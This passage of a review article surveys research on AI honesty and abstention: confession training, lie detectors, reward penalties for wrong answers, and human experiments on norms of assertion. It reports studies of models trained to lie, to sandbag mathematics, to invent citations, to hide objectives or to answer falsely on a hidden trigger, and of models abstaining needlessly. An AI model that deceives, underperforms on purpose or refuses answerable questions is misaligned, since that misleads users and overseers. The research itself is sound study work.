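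*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, uses the leaderboard to argue that more capable models have become more honest, but concedes that a capable model might recognize a test and behave accordingly. The leaderboard combines honest replies with evasive ones, so its scores could also rise because models have learned to dodge questions.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) looked for a link between MASK scores and deception elsewhere. It reran the public test on 12 models that also played a game in which an impostor has to fool the other players, and found no statistically significant relation between a model's MASK score and how often it won as the impostor. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate relation. The result is also compatible with the models being honest, since players in such a game expect bluffing and nobody counts it as a breach of the belief norm.

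### Training models to be honest

Developers can train a model for honesty by asking it to report on itself, without reading its internal states. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Joglekar published work on training models to write a confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the reward for an honest confession as separate from the reward for the task, so admitting a fault does not lower the task reward. The confessions had low false-negative rates, meaning they seldom failed to reveal misbehavior.

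Rewarding honest confessions applies the belief norm to what a model says about its own conduct, while other rewards shape the main answer. A chatbot could still tell a user that a bridge opened in 1917 and confess afterwards that it had made up the date, which helps only someone who reads the confession. The reward also depends on a judge that can tell whether a confession is honest. This is easier to judge when the model has ignored an instruction, which shows in its output, than when it has presented a guess as a fact.

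*Split Personality Training* also describes work by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives. Both methods change the weights behind the model's ordinary answers, so they could make it worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reviewer therefore cannot damage the main answer or make it more honest.

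Improvements after honesty training may have other causes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports fine-tuning two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 on honest replies and on follow-up questions about whether the previous reply was honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general chat dataset not designed to teach honesty, served as a control and also produced high honesty scores. A version of Alpaca with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek barely changed the scores. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca may have changed the models' values, so part of the gain may have come from the source of the answers.

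Other researchers change the activations directly. Ren and colleagues trained small adapters to shift a model's activations toward those it has when told to be honest. This raised the MASK score of Llama-2-13B by 13.1 points, while adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 8.8. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on known facts and on facts given in the prompt, and smaller on fabricated statistics.

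Rewards can also make a model less honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study problems with two possible verdicts, only one of which the model can support with a certificate that a program checks. The other verdict cannot be verified, so a model can bluff by giving it. They derive a condition for when a step of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, makes the model more honest:

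*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *r* is the reward for a certificate that passes, *b* is the reward for the unverifiable verdict, and *p̃* is the rate at which certificates pass, weighted toward problems on which the model's answer still varies. *κ* accounts for problems on which the unverifiable verdict is correct, which also train the model to give it. If half the certificates pass and *κ* is 0.2, honesty increases only when *r* is more than 2.4 times *b*.

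Both sides of the inequality change during training, because a model that practices producing certificates gets better at it, so the order of rewards affects the outcome. In all three runs on one set of logic problems, a model first trained with a high reward for certificates stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut. The same model fell to between 4% and 15% honest when it trained with the lower reward from the start.

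On an easier set of problems, a probe fitted before training could still recover the correct verdict from the activations after honesty collapsed. Training had changed what the model said but left that information intact. The strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues feared, in which a model comes to believe a falsehood that earns reward, did not occur. But the reward never depended on whether the model's statements matched its beliefs, so the experiment does not test the kind of training they thought might cause such delusion.

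### How well researchers can detect lies

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Like OpenAI's rule against lying, it excludes true statements that the model believes to be false.

Lie detectors are hard to test because someone first has to establish that the test model believes its statement is false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

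They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a hidden belief while the final answer denies it. One group deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and another invents academic citations about AI safety. To check that a belief went beyond the training examples, they set new tasks in which it would matter, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The better of the two base models acted on its supposed belief about gender in 78% of these tasks.

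They then compared detectors on the models trained to lie and on models prompted to lie about trivia. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
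| Probe read as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models of widely differing size, the detectors worked better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. Two of the three detectors did little or no better than guessing on trained lies. A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates how well it works, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They call the problem circular because they must already have detected a lie in some way to prove that the model holds a hidden belief.

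Published results also depend on technical details. An earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while falsely flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after correction the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Asad and colleagues got better results by asking models two separate questions about each answer: how likely it was to be true, and how firmly they could defend it. Models giving deceptive answers often reported low belief but strong commitment. When models were instructed to state falsehoods, a random deceptive answer had lower reported belief than a random honest one with a probability of up to 0.99. Without such instructions, the probability was up to 0.89. In a separate test, people compared deceptive answers and said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment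 78% of the time.

This method relies on models answering deceptively but reporting their beliefs candidly, which some models do not do. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to answer questions falsely whenever a message contained a hidden trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. They may have been lying in both their answers and their belief reports, or they may have believed the answers, and it is not possible to tell which from the reports.

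### What models predict that a speaker will say

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested which norm of assertion 12 models attribute to other speakers. It used sentences of the kind G. E. Moore noticed, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," always spoken by a fictional person called Robin. The models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. They accepted them much more readily when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, so their judgments depended on what Robin was doing as well as on the words.

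In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues described Robin in 12 situations that differed in the facts, her evidence and her beliefs. The models rated how likely she was to make each of four statements. The researchers compared the ratings with four candidate speakers:

- one who says anything true;
- one who says anything true when asserting, but is free of that rule when reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking;
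- one with the same freedom who otherwise asserts only what her evidence justifies;
- one with the same freedom who otherwise asserts only what she believes.

The belief norm fitted best for the Qwen and Gemma models and for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the fourth family, K2, the belief and justification norms fitted equally well when the models reasoned before answering. The two norms differ on a case in which Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it is not safe, contrary to her evidence.

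This supports the belief norm less than it seems to. Zheng and colleagues did not include the knowledge norm, the belief norm's main philosophical rival, among their candidates. The models also predicted what Robin would say, not what she would be entitled to say. People usually say what they believe, whichever norm is correct, so a good predictor would produce the same ratings even if Robin ought to keep quiet about the skywalk.

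Judgements about Robin also do not show how a model itself behaves. A person can see that a colleague should not have lied and still lie under pressure, and the models that Ren and colleagues tested, when pressured, contradicted answers they had given to neutral prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that most models applied their predictions inconsistently. When asked which situations might lie behind a Moorean sentence, the models often chose ones in which they had rated Robin as unlikely to say it. The two sets of judgements matched throughout in only 4 of 24 tests, which covered each model with and without reasoning. In some tests, the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in their reasoning more than 89% of the time, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox instead of working out what Robin could sincerely say.

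### The sincere mistake

The main objection to honesty as a training goal is that a model can be honest and still be wrong, as in the case of the shared misprint. MASK likewise counts a model as honest when it states a false belief that it holds.

Honesty lets people find out what a model believes, including things that no answer key contains. Outsiders may have no other way to check whether a model ignored an instruction, is hiding an ability or has a goal its developer did not intend. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous act may look like an accident, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. An honest model's mistakes are also easier to correct, because its answers show which of its beliefs are false.

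Cooney and colleagues also give reasons to limit this reply. A model could pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it, so even an honest report would not reveal the goal. The reply also assumes that people can tell which models are honest, and the detectors' results on trained liars suggest that people often cannot. For questions with checkable answers, then, accuracy is the better target. Honesty is worth training for separately because it covers a model's reports about itself, including how sure it is, and greater accuracy does not guarantee that these reports are honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also records "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

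## Experiments that train models to say "I don't know"

A model rewarded only for accuracy learns to guess, and one rewarded only for honesty can still state poorly grounded beliefs. Under the knowledge norm, it should withhold both kinds of answer. Developers train models to do this by fine-tuning them on examples where "I don't know" is the right reply, or by scoring their replies so that abstaining gets a higher reward than a bad guess.

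### Fine-tuning on sorted questions

When people write training examples that include facts the model doesn't know, such as the date of the obscure treaty, they can accidentally teach it to guess. Developers can avoid this by fitting the examples to what that particular model already knows.

1. The developer takes a large set of questions with an answer key and has the model answer each one several times.
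2. A program compares the answers with the key and sorts the questions. A question counts as known if the model is right often enough, for example seven times in ten.
3. For known questions, the training example keeps the correct answer. For the rest, the developer replaces it with "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on all the examples.

R-Tuning (Hanning Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds a phrase stating whether the model is sure of it.

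The same question can therefore teach one model to answer and another to abstain. The cutoff in step 2 acts as a confidence threshold. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes earlier results from teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that such models were right more often when they answered, but gave fewer right answers overall. Fine-tuning can also teach formulaic refusals, and rewording a question may change whether the model refuses.

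The program checks only whether an answer is right, so it misses cases where the chatbot learned the right answer from an unreliable source. If a chatbot learned the date of the bridge from the bad web page and answers "1911" ten times out of ten, the program counts the question as known, and the developer then trains the chatbot to answer it.

### Scoring right, wrong and "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives abstention its own score. GRPO, described earlier, then compares the score of each attempt at a question with the average score across all attempts in the group.

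Suppose a model tries a question four times and gives one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. "I don't know" scores below the average, so training makes it rarer. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the average falls to −0.25, so "I don't know" scores above it and training makes it more common. On an easier question, with two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the same penalty gives an average of 0.25, and training makes "I don't know" rarer again. Comparing each score with the question's average applies a threshold to each question, so the model never has to calculate one.

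The method works only if the model sometimes abstains during training, since the software cannot reward a reply that never occurs. Experimenters therefore give the model the option to abstain in the prompt or first fine-tune it on some examples of abstaining.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues published the most detailed test of such a reward in November 2025, under the name Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty that is fixed within each training run but varies between runs. A reply the grader cannot read loses a further half of the penalty.

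The researchers began with logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the islanders' statements. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles and tested it on 10,000 others. About a third were hard, with nested conditions such as "if and only if".

Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. The researchers report a wrong-answer rate below 2%, although their figures for a penalty of 1 (77.5% right, 19.5% abstained) leave 3% for wrong and unreadable replies. When the model answered, it was right 84% of the time with no penalty, 95% with a penalty of 1, and more than 99% with a penalty of 10.

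The model trained with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by training step 80. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones, so it had evidently not lost the ability to solve the easy puzzles. The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered in this way.

For a less artificial test, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics problems and measured it on 2,538 others.

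| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of them and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 percentage points, but right answers fell by 19. These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. However, the grader also overcounted wrong answers, since 10% to 21% of those it marked wrong differed from the answer key only in notation.

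Mohamadi and colleagues compared this with training a model to state its confidence, using a reward based on the Brier score, and letting it answer only when its confidence was above the threshold. The two methods would give the same results for a perfectly calibrated model, and they gave nearly the same results with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 10, the model that stated its confidence got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained directly got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. The model that stated its confidence withheld many right answers because its confidence in them was just below the threshold of 0.91.

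Users need different thresholds for different questions, so the researchers also trained a single model on penalties that varied from problem to problem and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to write the threshold into each question depends on models learning to adjust to a stated threshold much better than this.

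### Stating the rule in a prompt

Training with penalties for wrong answers increased abstention, while stating the penalties in a prompt mostly did not. Before any penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues told a small model in the prompt that it would lose 1 point or 5 points for a wrong answer to a medical question. It abstained on 6.6% and 5.9% of the questions, respectively. After training with those same penalties, it abstained on about 46% and 93%. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the eleven leading models mentioned earlier never abstained, whatever the stated penalty. On graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

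Models sometimes conclude in their reasoning that they should abstain, then answer anyway. On an ambiguous word problem about two salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong figure. In the September 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, models similarly registered signs that a question was unanswerable but did not use them enough. A penalty in training may therefore work mostly by changing the point at which a model acts on uncertainty it already registers. In the mathematics results, a small penalty removed many errors and few right answers, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

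Zong and colleagues tried to improve results by changing only the prompt, using a method they call I-CALM. They introduce it with the example of a person who was hurt in an accident and asks how long she has to file a claim. A friend who has only watched a lot of lawyer shows should say "I don't know", while one who recently filed a claim in the same court may reasonably answer. They cite Williamson's knowledge norm and treat abstaining as part of a duty not to mislead people with poorly supported claims.

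Their prompt has three parts. The model must state its confidence, it reads the payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and it reads five principles. Whenever the model abstains, it must also give its best guess, so the researchers can count how many right answers it held back. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. (The appendix lists the model under the identifier of GPT-5.5, without explanation.)

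| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Question and permission to say "I don't know" | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Confidence, payoffs and principles | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| The same without the principles | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| The same without the payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| The same without stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Adding the principles removed about nine wrong answers and four right ones per hundred questions. That is better than abstaining at random, since most of the answers given without the principles were right. But the simpler method of keeping the 56% of answers in which the model stated the most confidence did better for this model, with only 32% of those answers wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt beat this method.

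None of the five principles mentions knowledge. The researchers tested each principle alone and each combination of four. With all five, 35.5% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 41.8% when no principles were used.

| Principle | Nearest norm | Wrong with this principle alone | Wrong with only this one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth and do not lie or deceive | Truth and belief | 0.379 | 0.381 |
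| Show respect and humility | None | 0.379 | 0.372 |
| Assume nothing without evidence | Justified belief | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| Take responsibility for one's words | None | 0.395 | 0.359 |
| Honor reason and clarity | None | 0.383 | 0.361 |

The evidence principle worked best alone, and removing the truth principle hurt performance most. But the margin of error is about ±0.01, so chance could explain many of the differences. An instruction to be humble, which is not part of any norm of assertion, worked as well alone as an instruction to tell the truth. Zong and colleagues conclude that the principles have more effect than any extra instructions would, but their single-principle tests do not include a neutral text of similar length, so the effect could come largely from a general tone of caution.

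The model also did not respond to the payoffs in the way that would maximize its expected score. Without the principles, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 0.42 when the stated penalty rose from 1 to 100, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. When the credit for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had available, although abstaining was then worth far more than any right answer and it should never have answered.

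### Abstaining too much

The plain permission to abstain told models to say "I don't know" if they truly did not know. This is close to the knowledge norm, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, about as many as with the full prompt. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only about 30 of more than 14,000 questions (a coverage of 0.002). On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set, it answered none.

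A model that withholds a right answer breaks no norm of assertion, because such norms never require anyone to speak. Zong and colleagues therefore measure how well abstentions separate wrong answers from right ones. They add the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, then subtract 1. Perfect selection scores 1 and random abstention scores 0. With GPT-5 mini, the plain permission scored 0.345 and the full prompt scored 0.444. With Llama, the scores were 0.006 and 0.490.

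Scoring by the stated payoffs leads to the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 mini scored about 4,820 points on PopQA with the full prompt. It would have scored about 6,370 with the plain permission, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored about 5,710. The full prompt did worse than always abstaining because too many of its answers were wrong for a threshold of 0.7. Whether a model abstains too much depends on how much a withheld answer hurts the user, and the payoffs here treat that harm as small.

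Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on four-option medical questions, only half of which it could answer correctly. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer, the model answered 7% of the questions and gave up about seven in eight of the right answers it would otherwise have given. With a penalty of 10, it answered almost none. Neither result shows that training failed. At a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 91% likely to be right, and no version of the model was right more than 87% of the time when it answered. Still, such a model would be of little use to someone who wants help with medicine.

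### Questions that have no answer

The knowledge norm also covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal taste, concern recent events or have no known answer. A second model judges whether each reply abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

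The models did well on questions with no known answer and poorly on most other kinds. Abstention rates on the benchmark ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a medical one. Making a Llama model fifty times larger hardly changed its average rate. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of reasoning training is more likely to last, because it is consistent with the experiments in which rewarding only right answers reduced abstention to zero.

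Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain when a problem lacks the information needed to solve it, such as one that asks for the value of *x*² + *y* but never mentions *y* again. They fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used GRPO with about 30% unanswerable questions. The model earned 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a small checking model judged that it had also named the missing information. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

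On the researchers' own test, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share of these questions for which it correctly named what was missing rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52.2% of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and needless abstention rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

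Liang and colleagues conclude that their model learned to abstain without losing its ability to answer, which is true compared with the model they started from. But when they ran the same training without unanswerable questions, accuracy on answerable ones reached 67.5%, ten points higher than that of the model trained to abstain, while abstention on unanswerable ones was only 4.4%. The rate of needless abstention also depended heavily on the penalty for it, rising to 36.2% when there was none.

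This reward conflicts with the knowledge norm on any question that has an answer. A wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so guessing always scores higher, however little the model knows. The training therefore teaches a model to notice flawed questions but discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Penalizing wrong answers too could teach both skills, but a model that knows a question is sound would still have to judge whether it knows the answer.

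### Carrying the habit to new subjects

A speaker who follows the knowledge norm follows it in every subject. Mohamadi and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model does this. They trained their medical models on MedMCQA, whose questions are short tests of recall, and then tested them on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient's case and are about ten times as long.

| Penalty | Threshold | Answered, MedMCQA | Right among answers, MedMCQA | Answered, MedQA | Right among answers, MedQA |
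|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

The habit of abstaining carried over well to the unfamiliar questions. Each model's answers were still right more often than its threshold required, although the model with a penalty of 1 became noticeably less likely to abstain. But both sets are about medicine, so the result shows transfer to a new kind of question, not to a new subject. A stronger test would train a model to abstain on medical questions and then ask it about law or history.

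The other evidence on transfer is weaker. Liang and colleagues tested their model on two benchmarks not used in training. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 10 points on one and 9 on the other, compared with 59 on their own test, which came from the same sources as their fine-tuning examples. The original model already abstained 82.3% of the time on one of the two benchmarks, which left little room to improve. It abstained only 30.0% of the time on the other, so the small gain there suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to its training questions. The wide spread of scores in Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that models do not have one general skill of abstaining.

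### Grounds or difficulty

A reward for three outcomes doesn't depend on why a model abstains. The model might have noticed that it lacks good grounds, or it might have learned to abstain on questions that look hard. These two reasons are difficult to separate on the island puzzles, because the researchers labeled puzzles as hard by their nested conditions, and the words "if and only if" are visible to a model before it does any reasoning.

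The model tends to abstain on questions it would often get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues took the 154 mathematics problems that the model with a penalty of 1 usually declined and gave them to the model with no penalty, which got 33.6% of them right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems. On MedMCQA the gap was smaller, 37.6% compared with 50.1%. These results show that the model judges its chances fairly well, at least in mathematics, but a model that only judged how hard the questions were could produce the same figures.

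The stated reasons for abstaining mostly concern effort. The researchers read 44 abstentions on the puzzles. In 59% of them, the reason was a lack of time or that the problem was taking too long, and in 23% it was that the problem was too hard. Only 14% described reasoning that had reached a dead end, such as a contradiction. The prompt did limit length, so the reasons about time had some basis. But in one case, a model with a penalty of 10 followed the same steps that had led the unpenalized model to the solution, then abstained just before the end. The reasons were much the same whether abstaining had avoided an error or lost a right answer.

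Zong and colleagues split PopQA by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each answer. Adding the principles made GPT-5 mini withhold more of both its right and wrong answers about rare subjects than about common ones. The share of its right answers that it gave fell by 13 points for rare subjects and 9 for common ones. The principles seem to have made it more likely to withhold answers about rare subjects in general, whether or not the answers were right. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, gave a larger share of its right answers about rare subjects than about common ones.

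Mohamadi and colleagues also put each puzzle to the model repeatedly, with a penalty of 1, until it answered or had been asked 64 times. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell to 0.5%, and wrong answers rose to about 7%. Many of the abstentions therefore meant only that the model had not found the solution on that attempt. This is a good use of "I don't know" for a puzzle, since a person who has not yet solved it does not know the answer. But if the question were about a birthday the model never learned, asking 64 times would only produce a guess.

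These results fit a model that has learned to estimate how often it succeeds, which is the most that a threshold can teach. Such a model would still assert without hedging that a lottery ticket had lost. Testing whether a model responds to grounds would require keeping the question and answer the same and changing only the source. For example, the model could read the deadline for filing a claim on a court's website in one run and in the script of a television drama in another. The knowledge norm would require it to answer when it has the website and to abstain or hedge when it has only the drama, even if the drama happens to be right. Three-outcome training would teach it to do so only if relying on dramas had often led it to wrong answers before.

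## Experiments on how people judge human speakers

Experiments on human speakers already use a design that would show whether a model responds to its grounds. In a vignette experiment, each participant reads a randomly chosen version of a short story about a speaker. The question and answer stay the same across versions, but one fact behind them changes. If the groups judge the speaker differently, the changed fact is the likely cause. To test whether truth matters, researchers give the speaker good evidence in both versions but make her statement true in one and false in the other. The truth and knowledge norms forbid the false statement, while the belief and justified-belief norms permit it.

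### The watch collector

*The test of truth* (2013), by the philosopher John Turri, introduced the story that later researchers have copied and criticized most. Maria owns too many watches to remember, so she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. The inventory is right in one version of the story, but in the other it is wrong and she does not have the watch. Participants then say whether Maria should tell her guest that she has it.

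In the first experiment, with 66 Americans, 3% of those who read the true version said that Maria should not make the assertion, compared with about 80% of those who read the false version. Maria's evidence was the same in both versions.

Turri had asked participants whether Maria owned the watch before asking what she should say, which might have drawn their attention to truth. To test this, he gave the false version to 92 new participants and changed the preliminary question. Most still said that Maria should not make the statement, including 68% of those first asked whether her belief was reasonable, 86% of those first asked about the watch and 80% of those asked no preliminary question. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Three-quarters of the participants said that the truth had mattered more to them than Maria's evidence.

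Raising the stakes made no clear difference either. In a study of 105 people, 71% said Maria should not make the false statement to a curious neighbor, 65% said so for an insurance appraiser and 74% for a federal prosecutor. In another study, 100 people rated whether she should make a statement, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3. The average was 2.26 for the true statement and −0.66 for the false one, so disapproval was mild when people could rate its strength.

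In *The Distinctive "Should" of Assertability* (2017), Turri tested whether participants were thinking of some other kind of "should", such as a moral one. Two hundred people rated how far they agreed that Maria should say she had the watch, from 1 to 7, and also how false, immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal her statement would be. Agreement averaged 6.36 when her statement was true and 3.04 when it was false. The falsehood rating predicted agreement better than the other four ratings combined. In a second study, a boy camping during deer-hunting season asks his father whether two bangs were gunshots. Only the falsehood rating predicted whether the 104 participants thought the father should say yes.

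These results support the truth norm and the knowledge norm equally, since Maria's false statement breaks both. Turri favors the knowledge norm because of other experiments. *The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) describes one in which participants agreed that a speaker should say that avocados contain vitamin K if he knew it, and agreed much less if he did not. In another, the speaker's knowledge predicted participants' judgments better than the truth of the claim, his belief in it or his certainty.

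Turri's review, *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion* (2017), adds evidence from animals and young children. House sparrows and paper wasps, for example, attack rivals whose markings exaggerate their strength, and preschool children learn to trust informants who have been reliable. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reply that none of this evidence supports the knowledge norm in particular. A wasp that punishes a false signal at most enforces something like the truth norm, and the studies of children did not separate truth from knowledge or good evidence.

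### The stopped clock and the hunch

Kneer's 2018 paper reports four experiments that point the other way. He suspected that "should" was too strong a word for a norm of assertion, since being allowed to do something, such as wear jeans to a wedding, doesn't mean that you should do it. He therefore asked some participants whether the speaker should make the statement and others whether it was permitted or appropriate.

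In the first experiment, June is at a railway station when a friend on the phone asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5:30. In one version the clock works. In another it stopped weeks ago, but the time happens to be 5:30, which makes June's belief a Gettier case. In the third the clock has stopped and the time is 4:18. In the second experiment, Bob tells his wife that their friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to him, she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American, or with a Mercedes. After exclusions, 337 people judged June and 350 judged Bob.

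| Speaker and statement | "Should" say it | "Permitted" or "appropriate" to say it | Speaker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, true by luck | 95% | 93% | 34–38% |
| June, false | 65% | 85% | 21–24% |
| Bob, true by luck | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Bob, false | 65% | 90% | 14% |

Nearly everyone approved of the lucky statements, although only about a third thought the speakers knew them to be true. This is evidence against the knowledge norm. Most participants also approved of the false statements, which is evidence against the truth norm. Truth still had some influence, since a third of those who read the word "should" rejected the false statements.

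A third experiment, with 297 participants, used ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Julie tells her husband that there is yogurt in the fridge, and the four versions differ in whether she is right and whether luck is involved. In every version, ratings of whether she should say it, or whether saying it was appropriate, closely matched ratings of whether her belief was justified. They matched ratings of truth and knowledge less closely.

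The fourth experiment separated justified belief from mere belief. At an airport, a woman asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. In one version he has read this on the monitor, and in the other he cannot find the flight and has a hunch. Of 149 participants, 93% approved of his statement when he had read the monitor and 16% when he had a hunch, although 85% agreed that he believed his hunch. This result counts heavily against the belief norm, which permits Carlos to state the hunch. The justified-belief norm and the knowledge norm both forbid him to state it. The truth norm yields no prediction, because the story does not reveal the right gate.

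In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) repeated the test in three languages. He asked 461 participants, after exclusions, whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car when, unknown to him, she has changed to a German one. In the United States 80% said yes, in Germany 75% and in Japan 83%. Another 575 participants judged Carlos's assertion. When he had read the monitor, at least 96% in each country approved. When he had only a hunch, 12% approved in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. Kneer takes justified belief to be the norm in all three countries. He does not claim that it is universal, because all three are rich and industrialized and small-scale societies might differ.

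### Truth against good grounds

A false statement with good grounds and a true statement with bad ones provide the clearest test between the truth norm and the justified-belief norm, because each statement satisfies one norm and violates the other. Reuter and Brössel used both in *No Knowledge Required*, with a story about Maria, who keeps her watches in a safe. In one version, she has recently seen her Rolex there and tells a friend that it is in the safe, but a burglar has taken it. In the other, she has forgotten that she ever bought the Rolex and says that there is none in the safe, which is true because a burglar has taken it.

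Of those who read the first version, 90.9% said Maria was permitted to say what she said. Of those who read the second, 25.6% said she was permitted, 48.8% said she was not, and the rest did not know. In a parallel story about who was at a costume party, 81.0% said the false statement was permitted and 17.1% said the true one was. About 170 people took part in all.

Turri fairly objects in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021) that the two versions differ in too many ways. Maria affirms something in one and denies it in the other, her reasons differ, and participants choose from different answers. Participants may also have disapproved of Maria's forgetfulness rather than her statement. But in Kneer's airport story, whose versions differ much less, people also rejected a statement because the speaker lacked grounds for it.

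| Result | Norms it supports | Norms it counts against |
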